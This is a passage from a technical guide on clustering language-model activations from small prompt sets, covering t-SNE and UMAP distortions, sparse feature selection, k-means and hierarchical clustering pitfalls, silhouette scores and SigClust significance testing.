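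| Nearest neighbours counted | Average share from the same group |
|---|---|
| 5 | 69% |
| 15 | 61% |
| 30 | 54% |
| All 39 | 49% |

The groups might still appear on the map, because t-SNE and UMAP fit all the neighbour relations at once. But many of those relations are due to noise.

Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, ran t-SNE on 500 points of pure noise in 100 dimensions. At a perplexity of 2, the map seemed to show dramatic clusters. At 30, the points were spread almost evenly, which is a fair picture of noise in many dimensions. They recommend comparing maps at several perplexities and warn that some datasets give very different maps on repeated runs. With 40 prompts, only a narrow range of perplexities is high enough to avoid producing clumps from noise and low enough to keep two groups of 20 apart.

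### False and exaggerated clusters

When the data do contain well-separated clusters, t-SNE can find them. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, show that an early phase of the algorithm pulls the points of each cluster together. *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (2018) points out that whole clusters could still overlap on the map, making it hard to read, and gives conditions under which they don't. Both proofs assume that the data contain clusters, whereas a researcher looking at a plot has to infer whether they do.

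*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that this reasoning can fail, because a map with perfectly separated clusters can come from data in which the same clusters barely differ. Adding a constant to every squared distance multiplies all of a prompt's similarities by the same factor, and the scaling in step 1 cancels that factor. A large enough constant therefore makes the points almost equidistant without changing the map. Bergam and colleagues did this to measurements of 2,638 cells, and the altered data gave essentially the same map as the original.

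For activation vectors, this property is partly an advantage. In the running example, noise adds about 8,192 to every squared distance, but this does not affect the t-SNE map. With a squared gap of 640, the first component sorts nearly every prompt correctly, but distances average 90.5 within groups and 94.0 between them. The silhouette score, which compares these two averages and runs from −1 to 1, is about 0.04. A t-SNE map with two clear clusters would exaggerate the distances but show the correct groups. Bergam and colleagues drew maps of two groups in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, and the groups stayed just as visible as the points became nearly equidistant.

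The same property makes t-SNE unstable. Bergam and colleagues took 200 equidistant points, changed the squared distances by at most 1%, and got very different maps depending on which distances they changed. They also prove that nearly equidistant points can produce any map that t-SNE can produce. In the 40-prompt example, noise alone varies the squared distances by about 2%. However, Bergam and colleagues chose their changes deliberately, and random noise would rarely line up in the same way. The proof shows that two clean clusters can come from nearly equidistant points, but not how often they do. A researcher can estimate that by running t-SNE on many simulated datasets without groups.

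A single unusual prompt can also hide real groups. Bergam and colleagues mapped 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, then added one point at the overall mean. The two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE map, while a plot of principal components barely changed. The added point was the nearest neighbour of most of the others, so t-SNE assigned much of their similarity to it.

This could happen by accident with prompts if a researcher averaged five rewordings of one request but used single versions of the other 39. If the rewordings shared half their noise, the averaged vector would have 40% less noise variance than the others. Its squared distances to the other prompts would then be about 6,550 instead of 8,192, making it the nearest neighbour of every other prompt.

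t-SNE tends to pull outliers in toward the other points. Bergam and colleagues prove a limit on how far from the rest a t-SNE map can place any one point, however extreme that point is in the original data. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records in with the rest, while principal components kept most of them apart. A t-SNE map is therefore a poor way to spot a broken prompt.

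In less extensive tests of UMAP, nearly equidistant points again gave very different maps. A single central point distorted the map less than in t-SNE, but several such points could change the shape of the clusters considerably.

### What a map can support

Biologists use these maps to look for cell types, and have argued about them for years. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) argue that reducing hundreds or thousands of dimensions to two inevitably distorts the data, and they call such maps counter-productive for exploratory analysis. In *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) reply that this conclusion rests on inadequate measures of quality. They agree that the maps don't preserve distances, but find that they do preserve useful information about which cells are neighbours and which belong to the same class.

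The reply is convincing for single-cell data but less so for 40 prompts. Single-cell studies measure thousands to millions of cells, so a cluster can contain hundreds of them, and biologists can often check it against known cell types. With 40 prompts in 4,096 dimensions, the neighbour relations are unreliable, so a map that preserves them also preserves noise.

A map can still suggest which prompts to read together to see what they share. Colouring the points by topic or length may reveal nuisance variation that the researcher hadn't considered. But the sizes of the clusters, the distances between them and the width of the empty space are not evidence about the model. In examples from Wattenberg and colleagues, a cluster ten times as spread out as another looks about the same size on the map, and clusters at unequal distances look equally far apart.

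With so few prompts, a researcher can easily check a map against the original data by plotting all 780 distances as a grid, with the prompts in cluster order. In the altered cell data, such a grid showed the weak separation, but the t-SNE map did not. Software can help with larger sets. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* presents a tool that marks neighbours the map has placed far apart and distant points it has placed close together.

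Running a clustering algorithm on the map's coordinates is riskier than looking at the map. The algorithm treats the empty space as real distance, and any quality score calculated from the coordinates will reflect the same exaggeration. *Using UMAP for Clustering*, in the documentation for the umap-learn program, says that UMAP can improve clustering methods that look for dense regions, but calls the practice "somewhat controversial". It warns that UMAP doesn't fully preserve density and can split one cluster into several. The documentation's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that k-means is a poor choice for clustering UMAP's output, because the clusters often aren't round.

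Analysts usually do not need to cluster the map. *TopoMetry systematically learns and evaluates the latent geometry of single-cell data* describes the standard workflow for single-cell data, in which analysts compute principal components, build a graph of nearest neighbours, cluster that graph, and use UMAP to display the result.

### When only a few neurons differ

The threshold of about 40 for the squared gap assumes that the difference between groups is spread over many neurons. If it is concentrated in a few, most of the table is pure noise and a researcher can gain a lot by discarding it. Jin, Ke and Wang (2015), in *Phase Transitions for High Dimensional Clustering and Related Problems*, study a method called IF-PCA, short for "important features PCA". With unit noise and the midpoint of the two groups subtracted, it has three steps:

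1. For each neuron, add up its squared values over the n prompts. For a neuron that doesn't differ between the groups, this total averages n, with a standard deviation of √(2n).
2. Keep the neurons whose totals lie at least √(2q log d) standard deviations above n, where q is a setting that the user chooses.
3. Compute the first principal component of the neurons that remain, and sort the prompts by the sign of their scores.

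Suppose the squared gap is 36, just below the threshold, and comes entirely from four neurons whose group means are 3 apart. A useless neuron's total averages 40, with a standard deviation of about 9, while a useful neuron's total averages 130. With q set to 1, the cutoff is about 76, so all four useful neurons will probably pass, along with about two of the 4,092 useless ones. That leaves about six dimensions instead of 4,096, and the first component should now sort nearly every prompt correctly, whereas with all the neurons it would do no better than guessing.

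If 400 neurons shared the same squared gap, each useful total would average only 41, and screening couldn't find them.

The method is harder to use on real activations because it requires each neuron's noise variance. Applied directly, it would select the neurons with very large values. Scaling every neuron to the same variance doesn't help, because the totals then become equal and can't be used to choose between neurons. A researcher would instead have to look at the shape of each neuron's distribution, for example whether the values form two clumps. Screening can also pick neurons that respond to topic or length, since these vary between prompts as behaviour does.

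### Impossible, possible and practical

Jin and colleagues use a "rare and weak" signal model to work out when any method can succeed. In this model, each neuron is useful with a small probability, and all useful neurons differ between the two groups by the same amount. For n prompts and d neurons, they write n = d^θ, the share of useful neurons as d^−β, and half the difference at each useful neuron as d^−α. With 40 prompts and 4,096 neurons, θ is log 40 / log 4,096, or about 0.44.

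For a given θ, α and β determine whether clustering is possible as d grows. Their boundaries, expressed as squared gaps with s as the number of useful neurons, are as follows.

| Useful neurons, s | Impossible if the squared gap is below | Known efficient methods work above |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 (√n) | 4 | 4 |
| 6 to 40 (n) | 4 | 4s/√n |
| 40 to 64 (√d) | 4s/n | 4s/√n |
| 64 to 405 (√(nd)) | 4s/n | 4√(d/n), about 40 |
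| More than 405 | 4d/s | 4d/s |

With 20 useful neurons, for example, clustering is impossible below a squared gap of 4 and practical above about 13. Between these values, the data contain enough information to sort the prompts, but Jin and colleagues know of no efficient method for doing so. With 64 to 405 useful neurons, their best efficient method is ordinary principal components, so the threshold is again 40.

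Jin and colleagues have not proved that efficient methods can't do better. For 64 to 405 useful neurons, they only conjecture it. For 6 to 64, they have stronger grounds, which depend on a widely used but unproven assumption that a certain graph problem is hard.

The last row of the table depends on all the useful neurons shifting in the same direction, so that adding up a prompt's values reveals its group. When a language model refuses, we should expect some neurons to rise and others to fall, so the shifts would largely cancel in the sum.

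In principle, a researcher could reach the limit by trying every set of s neurons and keeping the one with the strongest pattern. There are about 7 × 10⁵³ sets of 20 neurons, but with only 40 prompts, the researcher could instead go through all 550 billion ways to split the prompts and pick the best 20 neurons for each. That takes a few quadrillion additions, which modern hardware can manage. The real obstacle at this size is that, with so many sets to choose from, some may fit the noise better than the true set fits the groups.

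This reflects a wider problem with the table, which leaves out factors that grow with the logarithm of d. These factors make no difference in the limit, but they can matter at d = 4,096, where log d is 8.3. In a closer analysis of IF-PCA with roughly 6 to 64 useful neurons, Jin and colleagues multiply the squared gap by √(4r log d), where r lies between 0 and 1. This factor is 5.8 at r = 1. Since the table's two columns never differ by more than a factor of 6.3, the logarithms could cover almost the whole region between them.

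For 20 useful neurons, the closer analysis raises the required squared gap from 13 to about 27, and even that is optimistic for 40 prompts. At a gap of that size, a screen using the theorem's cutoff would keep only two or three of the 20 useful neurons and nearly 20 useless ones. So the model is a good guide to what makes clustering easier, such as a large difference in a handful of neurons, but we can't use it to tell which side of a boundary a real set of 40 prompts is on.

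One of its results, useful at any size, is that clustering can succeed under some conditions even when screening neurons one at a time can't identify the ones that matter. A good split of the prompts therefore doesn't guarantee that the selected neurons matter.

### Sparse principal components

Sparse principal component analysis also assumes that few neurons matter, but it finds a direction whose weights are mostly zero instead of screening the neurons first. The simplest version computes the ordinary first principal component and sets its small weights to zero.

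*Consistency of Sparse PCA in High Dimension, Low Sample Size Contexts* (Shen, Shen and Marron, 2011) analyses sparse PCA with the number of samples fixed and the number of dimensions d growing. Suppose the variance along the first true direction grows like d^a, and that direction has about d^b nonzero weights. Ordinary PCA recovers the direction only if a is above 1, but in the paper's main example sparse PCA needs only a to be above b. If a is below b, even a version that knows which weights are nonzero fails. In the example with four useful neurons and a squared gap of 36, the variance is 10, so a = 0.28 and b = 0.17. These values favour sparse PCA because a is above b, although a single dataset can't establish how the variance or the number of nonzero weights grows with d.

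The result depends on the cutoff below which weights are set to zero. Yata and Aoshima (2022), in *Automatic sparse PCA for high-dimensional data*, tried two cutoffs on 33 B-cell and 33 T-cell tumour samples. The higher cutoff separated the types more clearly than ordinary principal components did, but it left the first two directions about 15 degrees from perpendicular, a sign that at least one of them was wrong. They propose a method that sets the cutoff automatically. Without such a method, a researcher who tries several cutoffs and keeps the clearest plot may be choosing a pattern produced by noise, as can also happen when choosing among layers.

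### Sparse autoencoder features

Researchers can also choose features from a sparse autoencoder, which converts an activation vector into thousands of feature values, most of them zero. It then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of learned directions, one for each active feature. The set of directions is called a dictionary, and researchers train it on a large collection of text.

A dictionary can help by separating different properties of a prompt into different columns. If one feature responds to chemistry and another to requests that the model refuses, a researcher can drop the first and keep the second. A dictionary might also concentrate a behaviour spread over thousands of neurons into a few features, and screening works well in that case.

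Clusters of feature values also depend on the text used to train the dictionary, as well as on the model and the prompts. With 40 prompts and a squared gap of 81, the first principal component has a cosine of only 0.35 with the true direction. The dictionary's directions are learned from far more text, so the 40 prompts are needed only to identify the relevant ones. This works only if the dictionary has a suitable direction, and a distinction that was rare in the training text may have no feature of its own. The features also omit any part of the activation vector that the autoencoder doesn't reconstruct, and small shifts spread over many directions can disappear when weak features become zero.

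In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) used a tool called FeatureFinder to test clustering on such features. They ran 10,000 prompts, 500 in each of 20 languages, and took the feature values at the first layer of one of Google's Gemma 2 models. FeatureFinder normalises each prompt's values, takes logarithms, computes up to 200 principal components and links each prompt to its 15 nearest neighbours. It then groups prompts that have many links to one another.

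| Method | Adjusted Rand index | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour graph | 0.315 | 0.005 |
| Hierarchical clustering | 0.130 | 0.078 |
| K-means | 0.118 | 0.112 |
| Random groups | 0.000 | −0.042 |

The neighbour graph agreed best with the true languages, but its score of 0.315 is far from 1, even though language is one of the easiest things to recognise from a prompt's words. The silhouette scores rank the three clustering methods in the opposite order, so a researcher who had no labels and relied on silhouette scores would have picked the worst method.

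In a smaller test with 17 languages and 200 prompts in each, the index fell to about 0.03 or less at all 18 settings. The method produced between 185 and 396 clusters for the 17 languages. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando attribute the drop to the smaller amount of data. They may be right, but the languages also changed, and no test varied only the number of prompts. Even the smaller test had 85 times as many prompts as the running example.

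FeatureFinder clusters the prompts without labels, but it still needs group labels to find the features that mark each group. Its statistical tests also let through many candidate features. For the Semitic languages, 3,394 passed, and a language model judged only six of these to be specific and relevant. The language test did not include clusters of the model's ordinary activations, so it is unclear whether using sparse features helped.

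## Choosing and running a clustering algorithm

With 40 prompts, two algorithms can sort the same activations into different groups, and so can one algorithm run from different starting points. The most common algorithm, k-means, may not sort the prompts at all.

### How k-means gets stuck

The usual way to run k-means is Lloyd's algorithm:

1. Choose k starting centres, or a starting grouping and the mean of each group.
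2. Assign each prompt to the nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the mean of the prompts assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no prompt changes group.

The total squared distance never rises, so the algorithm always stops, but it can stop far from the best grouping. It stops at a fixed point, which is a grouping that steps 2 and 3 leave unchanged. *An Observation on Lloyd's k-Means Algorithm in High Dimensions* (Silva-Sánchez and Lederman, 2025) proves that for two groups with enough noise and enough dimensions, almost every possible grouping is a fixed point, so k-means usually returns the grouping it started with.

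The running example shows why. Suppose the 40 activation vectors are pure unit noise and we split them at random into 20 and 20. Each prompt makes up a twentieth of its own group's centre, which pulls that centre towards it. Its squared distance to its own centre averages 4,096 × (1 − 1/20), or about 3,891, and to the other centre 4,096 × (1 + 1/20), or about 4,301. The difference is about 410, with a standard deviation of about 40, so a prompt would switch groups only if chance produced a deviation of about ten standard deviations. Even summed over all 40 prompts and all 550 billion ways to split them, the chance of a single switch is below one in a billion.

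This calculation is separate from Silva-Sánchez and Lederman's proof, which gives a much looser bound. For pure noise at this size, their bound allows each prompt up to an 8% chance of moving. It guarantees that almost all groupings of 40 points are fixed only when there are more than 40,000 dimensions. They call the bound conservative, and the problem clearly begins at far fewer dimensions.

For an equal split, the ratio of the average difference to its standard deviation is √(effective dimension / n). With 40 prompts, the ratio is about 10 when the effective dimension is 4,096 and 1.6 when it is 100. At 1.6, each prompt has about a 6% chance of moving in the first round, so two or three usually move, and the algorithm can begin to improve on its initial split. Real activations often have a low effective dimension, so k-means may get stuck less often on them than on unit noise.

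Real groups don't help k-means much unless they are far apart. If a split is correct except for one swapped pair, the gap between the groups pulls each misplaced prompt towards its proper group by 0.9 × gap². K-means corrects the swap only if this pull exceeds 410, which requires a squared gap above about 455. At a squared gap of 126, the best methods can sort every prompt correctly, but k-means wouldn't fix even the one swapped pair. From a random start with 12 refusals on one side and 8 on the other, the squared gap would have to be about 2,000.

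### Starting points and reduced dimensions

Silva-Sánchez and Lederman tested k-means on 40 points in two equal groups, repeating each setting 100 times. They started it from a random grouping, from two randomly chosen points, or with k-means++, which favours points far from the earlier centres when picking later ones. Past a certain number of dimensions, k-means did worse as more were added, even though the groups differed in every dimension and each extra one made them easier to tell apart. The decline appeared with all three starting methods and was sharpest with random groupings.

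At high dimension, k-means failed because its search missed better groupings. The groupings it returned had a larger total squared distance, which k-means tries to minimise, than the true groups. Two simple alternatives made use of the extra dimensions: running k-means on the first four principal component scores, and splitting the points by the sign of the first score.

In the 40-prompt example, k-means++ chooses its second centre almost at random, because the prompts are all about equally far apart. Suppose the squared gap is 81 and the two starting prompts happen to come from different groups. Assigning every other prompt to the nearer starting prompt sorts about 64% of them correctly, and k-means stops at that assignment. Splitting the prompts by the sign of the first component sorts 94% correctly.

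Reducing the data to four scores brings the ratio down to about 0.3, so prompts can move freely between groups. It also keeps the axis that separates the groups, if that axis is among the first four components. In the example, the first two components have nearly equal variances, but only the first separates the groups. Splitting the prompts along the first component reduces the squared distance by about 98 per prompt, compared with 76 along the second, where the prompts form a single bell curve. K-means should therefore usually choose the right axis, although with 40 prompts another could look better by chance.

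Hartigan's method is another remedy, and it keeps all the dimensions. It moves one prompt at a time and leaves that prompt out of its own group's centre when comparing distances. In pure noise, this favours neither group on average. The method still needs many starts, because a grouping can get stuck for other reasons.

### Hierarchical clustering

Hierarchical clustering doesn't require choosing a starting point. It begins with every prompt in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups, until one is left or the user stops it. Its variants differ in how they measure closeness. Single linkage uses the shortest distance between members of two groups, and average linkage uses the average distance. Ward's method merges the pair that adds least to the total squared distance, the same quantity k-means tries to minimize.

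Merges are final, and the first ones rely on the least information. At a squared gap of 81, the closest of the 780 pairs comes from the same group only about 80% of the time. With Ward's method, merging two sets of prompts from the same group adds about 4,096 to the within-cluster sum of squares on average, whatever their sizes. Merging sets from different groups adds a further gap²/2 when each set is one prompt, and 10 × gap² when each is a whole group of 20. The difference is therefore clearest at the last merge, but by then earlier mistakes have mixed the groups.

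The right two groups are guaranteed only if every merge within a group comes before any merge across groups. *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering* (2014) proves a result of this kind for Ward's method, by requiring the largest possible linkage value within a group to be smaller than the smallest one across groups. For single linkage, Even and colleagues show that a squared gap of a constant times (log n + √(d log n)) is enough to recover the groups exactly. For the 40 prompts, this is about 127 times a constant they don't specify. Unlike the threshold for principal components, this threshold rises slightly as prompts are added.

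### When one group is more spread out

Unequal noise can make hierarchical clustering fail even when the gap between groups is large. Terada (2013), in *Clustering for high-dimension, low-sample size data using distance vectors*, derives the condition for members of the same group to merge first when n is fixed and d is very large. The condition holds when the noisier group's total noise variance exceeds the other's by less than the squared gap. If the difference is larger, prompts in the noisier group are closer to the quieter group than to each other. With a squared gap of 81, a 2% difference in noise is enough to violate the condition.

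In *On Perfect Clustering of High Dimension, Low Sample Size Data*, Sarkar and Ghosh (2016) drew 50 points from a tight group and 50 from a spread-out one. The squared distance per dimension approached 1 within the tight group, 4 within the spread-out group and 3.5 between them. Average linkage joined the tight group in its first 49 merges, then added the spread-out points to it one at a time. When two clusters remained, 99 points were in one and a single point was in the other. Single linkage did the same, as did complete linkage, which uses the longest distance between two groups.

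K-means also did badly on these data. A bad start explains this better than Sarkar and Ghosh's argument that the total squared distance is smallest when one point is split off. Their own distances give a smaller total for the correct groups (about 122 per dimension) than with one point split off (146). If k-means starts from one point in each group, all the other spread-out points are nearer to the tight starting point (3.5) than to the spread-out one (4). The spread-out starting point is then left alone in its cluster, and the algorithm stops.

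A better measure of similarity uses more of the distance table. Two points in the spread-out group are far from each other, but their distances to any other point are about equal. Sarkar and Ghosh therefore compare two points by how much their distances to all the others differ on average. With this measure, average linkage and k-means both sorted the same data perfectly in high dimensions. Terada's similar method treats each point's list of distances as a new vector and clusters those vectors with a standard algorithm.

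Either method can separate groups that differ only in spread, like the quiet and loud points in Kent's example. For prompts this could be a drawback, because the clusters may reflect vector length instead of whether the model refuses. Terada shows that lists of inner products avoid this because, in the limit, they separate groups only by differences in their means. In the running example, the squared distance between two prompts is about 0.45 standard deviations larger when they come from different groups. The squared distance between their lists of inner products is about 0.87 standard deviations larger, because each comparison uses the other 38 prompts.

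*Hierarchical clustering with dot products recovers hidden tree structure* (Gray, Rubin-Delanchy and colleagues, 2023) instead changes the merging rule. Each step merges the two groups with the largest average inner product between their members. Noise increases the distance between two prompts but on average doesn't change their inner product, so differences in spread matter less.

Gray and colleagues tested the rule on data with known hierarchies, such as newsgroup posts sorted by topic. They measured how well the order of merges matched each hierarchy, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none. Their rule scored 0.26 on the newsgroups, compared with 0.18 for Ward's method, and 0.34 on zebrafish cells, compared with 0.30. It had no advantage on share prices. These datasets had between 368 and about 5,000 items, so the results are weak evidence of how the rule would perform on 40 prompts.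 In a simulation with only ten items, reducing dimensions first made the estimated inner products worse, so with few prompts it is better to apply the rule to the full table. The table should come from centred data.

### Density, mixture and spectral methods

Density-based methods identify clusters as regions where points are packed together. DBSCAN uses one distance threshold for the whole dataset. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) describes HDBSCAN as an extension that removes the need for a single threshold. Both need an estimate of local density, which 40 points in 4,096 dimensions can't provide. The distances between prompts average 90.5 with a standard deviation of about 1, so a radius of 87 would contain almost no neighbours and a radius of 94 would contain almost all.

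HDBSCAN can label points as noise instead of assigning them to a cluster. *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders* (2024) found that it often rejected half the samples. It agreed best with the true labels when only the samples it kept were counted. In a study of AI agents discussed later, density clustering left most points ungrouped. Leaving out a few unusual prompts can help, but with 40 prompts, too few may remain to compare with the behaviour.

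A Gaussian mixture model treats the data as a blend of bell-shaped groups and estimates each group's mean, covariance matrix and share of the data. In 4,096 dimensions, each covariance matrix has about 50 times as many distinct entries as the whole activation table. Assuming equal noise in all directions avoids estimating those entries, but prompts still tend to stay in their starting groups, as they do in k-means, because a difference of 410 in squared distance gives odds of about e²⁰⁵ to 1 in favour of a prompt's current group. With 40 prompts, a mixture of two groups is reasonable on two principal component scores, where it has 11 numbers to estimate, but not on four, where it has 29.

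Spectral clustering converts the distance D between two prompts into a similarity, often exp(−D²/2σ²). It then uses the main patterns in the similarity table as new coordinates and usually runs k-means on them. It avoids estimating covariances but requires choosing the width σ. If 2σ² is 100, an ordinary chance difference of 181 in squared distance changes a similarity sixfold, while a squared gap of 81 about doubles it. If 2σ² is in the thousands, the similarities fall almost linearly with squared distance, and the result should be close to that of principal components. In Sarkar and Ghosh's example, spectral clustering with distance-based similarities also did poorly until they replaced the distances.

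### The silhouette score and the number of clusters

When there are no labels, researchers often judge clusters by the silhouette score. For each prompt, let a be its average distance to the other members of its cluster, and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The prompt's silhouette is

(b − a) / the larger of a and b

and the score for the whole grouping is the average over all prompts. A value near 1 means compact, well-separated clusters, and a value near 0 means that prompts are about as close to another cluster as to their own.

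The silhouette score depends heavily on the number of dimensions. At a squared gap of 81, the correct grouping of the 40 prompts scores only about 0.005 on the full activations, because noise makes up almost all of every distance. But in one dimension, cutting a single bell curve with no groups in half gives a score of about 0.55. Groups drawn along the first principal component of pure noise could therefore score far higher than correct groups do on the full activations.

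Researchers also use the silhouette to choose k, by clustering with several values and keeping the one with the highest score. *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (2024), a study of how people oversee privacy in language model agents, tried every k from 2 to 30 with k-means and got a silhouette of 0.43 at k = 5. Hierarchical clustering of the same features gave three clusters and a silhouette of 0.40. These scores are too close to help much in deciding between three clusters and five.

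Neither search could have returned one cluster, because b is undefined without a second cluster. The same is true of any search that keeps the clustering with the highest silhouette, even if the algorithm can return a single cluster, as DBSCAN can. A researcher who wants to know whether the prompts form groups at all needs to test one cluster against two, as described in the next section.

Another common rule is to plot the total squared distance against k and look for an elbow, the point after which extra clusters reduce it much less. The privacy study also used this rule. In the 40-prompt example with pure noise, each extra cluster removes about a fortieth of the total by having its own centre. A squared gap of 81 raises the share removed by the first split from about 2.6% to 3.1%, a difference that would be hard to see on a plot.

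### Silhouette and labels in a large comparison

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, compared silhouette scores with agreement with labels on 4,663 templates for prompt injection, an attack in which a language model follows instructions contained in text supplied as data. They labelled each template using PIAtlas, their classification of how such attacks are built, and converted the text into vectors with two encoders. They ran one of these, F2LLM, with and without an instruction to represent a text's rhetorical strategy instead of its topic. K-means, Ward's method and a Gaussian mixture each produced 33 clusters, while HDBSCAN determined the number from the data. Each table cell gives the silhouette score, then the adjusted Rand index, which measures agreement with the labels.

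| Encoder | K-means | Ward | Gaussian mixture | HDBSCAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F2LLM | 0.091, 0.137 | 0.090, 0.051 | 0.088, 0.120 | 0.319, 0.050 |
| F2LLM with instruction | 0.122, 0.387 | 0.095, 0.147 | 0.113, 0.346 | 0.333, 0.027 |
| Qwen3 | 0.088, 0.055 | 0.092, 0.048 | 0.092, 0.048 | 0.403, −0.023 |

Among the methods that made 33 clusters, k-means on F2LLM with the instruction had both the highest silhouette and the best agreement with the labels. HDBSCAN had by far the highest silhouettes overall, but its agreement with the labels was the lowest or close to it. It made between 2 and 16 clusters, and its silhouettes cover only the templates it kept. It rejected 70% of the templates with plain F2LLM and 81% with Qwen3. Silhouettes are therefore comparable only between groupings of the same items into the same number of clusters. Even then they can be misleading. In the FeatureFinder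 test on 20 languages, ranking the methods by silhouette gave the wrong order.

The choice of encoder mattered more than the choice of algorithm. With k-means, adding the instruction to F2LLM nearly tripled the agreement. Results also depended on the starting points, even though each run kept the best of ten starts. Over five runs with different random seeds, the adjusted Rand index for k-means on F2LLM with the instruction averaged 0.404, with a spread of 0.048.

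These results come from 117 times as many items as the running example has, and the vectors come from text encoders, not from the model under attack. Damianakis and Psounis also took the number 33 from their labels, so someone clustering without labels wouldn't have it. Nuisance variation was strong despite the instruction. When two templates used the same techniques but came from different benchmarks, they shared a cluster 0.2% of the time, compared with 4.8% for random pairs. The clusters separated techniques within a benchmark, but differences in wording kept templates from different benchmarks apart.

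### A default procedure

For a few dozen prompts and a question about two kinds of behaviour, a reasonable default is:

1. Centre the activations, subtract the means of known nuisance groups such as topics, and compute the inner-product table.
2. Compute the principal component scores. Sort the prompts by their first score and try all 39 places to cut the list, keeping the cut with the smallest total squared distance. This is k-means in one dimension, and it finds the best answer without any starting points. It also adapts to unequal groups better than a cut at zero.
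3. Run k-means with k = 2 on the first few scores, from at least 100 random starts, and keep the grouping with the smallest total. The behaviour may lie on the second or third component. Fix the number of scores in advance, or choose it with a noise comparison that uses no labels.
4. Run hierarchical clustering on the full inner-product table, merging by the largest average inner product.
5. Compare the groupings with the adjusted Rand index. Agreement is only mild support, because all the methods use the same table and can fit the same noise. If they disagree, read the prompts that change sides.
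6. Look at the size and spread of each cluster. A cluster of one or two prompts, or one much more spread out than the other, suggests an unusual prompt or unequal noise.

The number of clusters, k, stays at 2 because the question is about two behaviours, and trying other values makes a good score more likely to arise by chance. If topic or format could still divide the prompts, a researcher might also run k = 4, provided they decide this before seeing the results. Density-based clustering and full Gaussian mixtures are better suited to sets of hundreds or thousands of prompts. The procedure takes seconds on 40 prompts, so a researcher can write it as a single program and run it unchanged on simulated data that contains no groups.

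## Testing clusters against chance

K-means will divide any 40 prompts into two groups whose activations differ, because it groups similar activations together. An ordinary significance test doesn't account for this, because it assumes that someone fixed the groups before seeing the data. To find out whether clusters reflect more than chance, a researcher has to compare them with the clusters that the same procedure finds in data with no real groups.

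### Why an ordinary test misleads

Suppose the scores of 40 prompts along one axis come from a single bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and we split the scores at the mean. The upper half averages √(2/π), or about 0.8, and the lower half about −0.8. The difference between the halves therefore accounts for 2/π of the variance, about 64%, even though the scores all come from one group. A t-test, the standard test for a difference between two averages, would typically give a p-value below one in a billion.

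The same thing happens in 4,096 dimensions. With unit noise and two groups of 20 fixed in advance, the squared distance between the group means is about 410, give or take 9. If we instead split the prompts by the sign of their first principal component score, the squared distance rises to about 460. A test that ignores how we chose the groups would give a p-value of around one in ten million.

Setting some prompts aside for the test doesn't prevent false positives. In *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, Chen and Witten (2022) clustered part of a dataset with no real groups, assigned each remaining point to the cluster of its nearest neighbours, and tested only the points assigned this way. The test still produced far too many false positives, because it used the same values that had determined each point's cluster.

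### How SigClust works

Liu and colleagues introduced a test called SigClust in 2008 for data with many more dimensions than samples. It treats a single cluster as a multivariate Gaussian, a cloud of points that follows a bell curve in every direction and can be round or stretched. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding*, describe the steps:

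1. Split the data into two groups with k-means and compute the cluster index. This is the total squared distance from the points to their own group's mean, divided by the total squared distance to the overall mean. It is 0 if every point lies exactly on its group's mean and 1 if the two means coincide.
2. Estimate how much a single Gaussian would have to vary along each principal axis to resemble the data.
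3. Simulate many datasets of the same size from that Gaussian, perhaps 1,000.
4. Cluster each simulated dataset and compute its index.
5. Take as the p-value the share of simulated indices that are as small as the real one.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on false findings in interpretability, calculates the p-value after adding 1 to both the number of equally strong simulated results and the number of simulations. This keeps the p-value valid with any number of simulations, but 20 simulations can't give a value below 1/21, or about 0.048.

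The variances in step 2 matter because a stretched cloud is easier to split than a round one. Huang and colleagues show that, with unlimited data from one Gaussian, the best split gives

cluster index = 1 − (2/π) × (largest variance / total variance)

In Lee's recordings from Gemma 3 4B, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance at one layer. Splitting a single Gaussian with that shape would remove about 59% of the squared distance, giving an index of about 0.41. How strongly an index suggests real clusters therefore depends on the shape of the cloud.

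### Estimating the variances from too few prompts

Rotating or shifting the data doesn't change the cluster index, so SigClust needs only the variances along the principal axes, not the whole covariance matrix. But 40 prompts give only 39 nonzero variances for 4,096 axes.

The original method, hard thresholding, estimates a background noise level and raises every smaller variance to that level. It leaves larger variances unchanged, although with few samples they are much too large. In the running example without groups, every true variance is 1, but the 39 sample variances lie between about 83 and 124. Keeping those and setting the other 4,057 to 1 roughly doubles the total variance.

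Hard thresholding causes false positives when the cloud has one long axis. Suppose there are 100 points in 1,000 dimensions, with a variance of 100 along one axis and 1 along each of the others. The long axis holds 9% of the true variance but only about 5.5% of the estimated variance after hard thresholding. The simulated clouds are therefore too round, which makes them harder to split than the real data, so the split of the real data looks exceptional.

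Soft thresholding subtracts the same constant from each large variance, with the constant set so that the total variance matches the data. Huang and colleagues tested both methods on single Gaussians of this size, with different variances along the long axis. A test at the 5% level should reject about five of every 100 such datasets.

| Variance of the long axis | True variances | Hard | Soft | Combined |
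|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 4 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| 30 | 7 | 58 | 6 | 5 |
| 100 | 4 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The two methods tend to fail in different settings, so Huang and colleagues recommend combining them. The combined method simulates each dataset with both sets of variances and keeps the smaller index. It rejected at most five of 100 datasets in each of their 31 settings.

The 19 false positives that occurred when the test used the true variances can't come from errors in estimating them. Huang and colleagues don't explain these false positives, but k-means may be responsible, since it often gets stuck near its starting point in such data. A researcher should run k-means from the same number of starting points on the real and simulated data.

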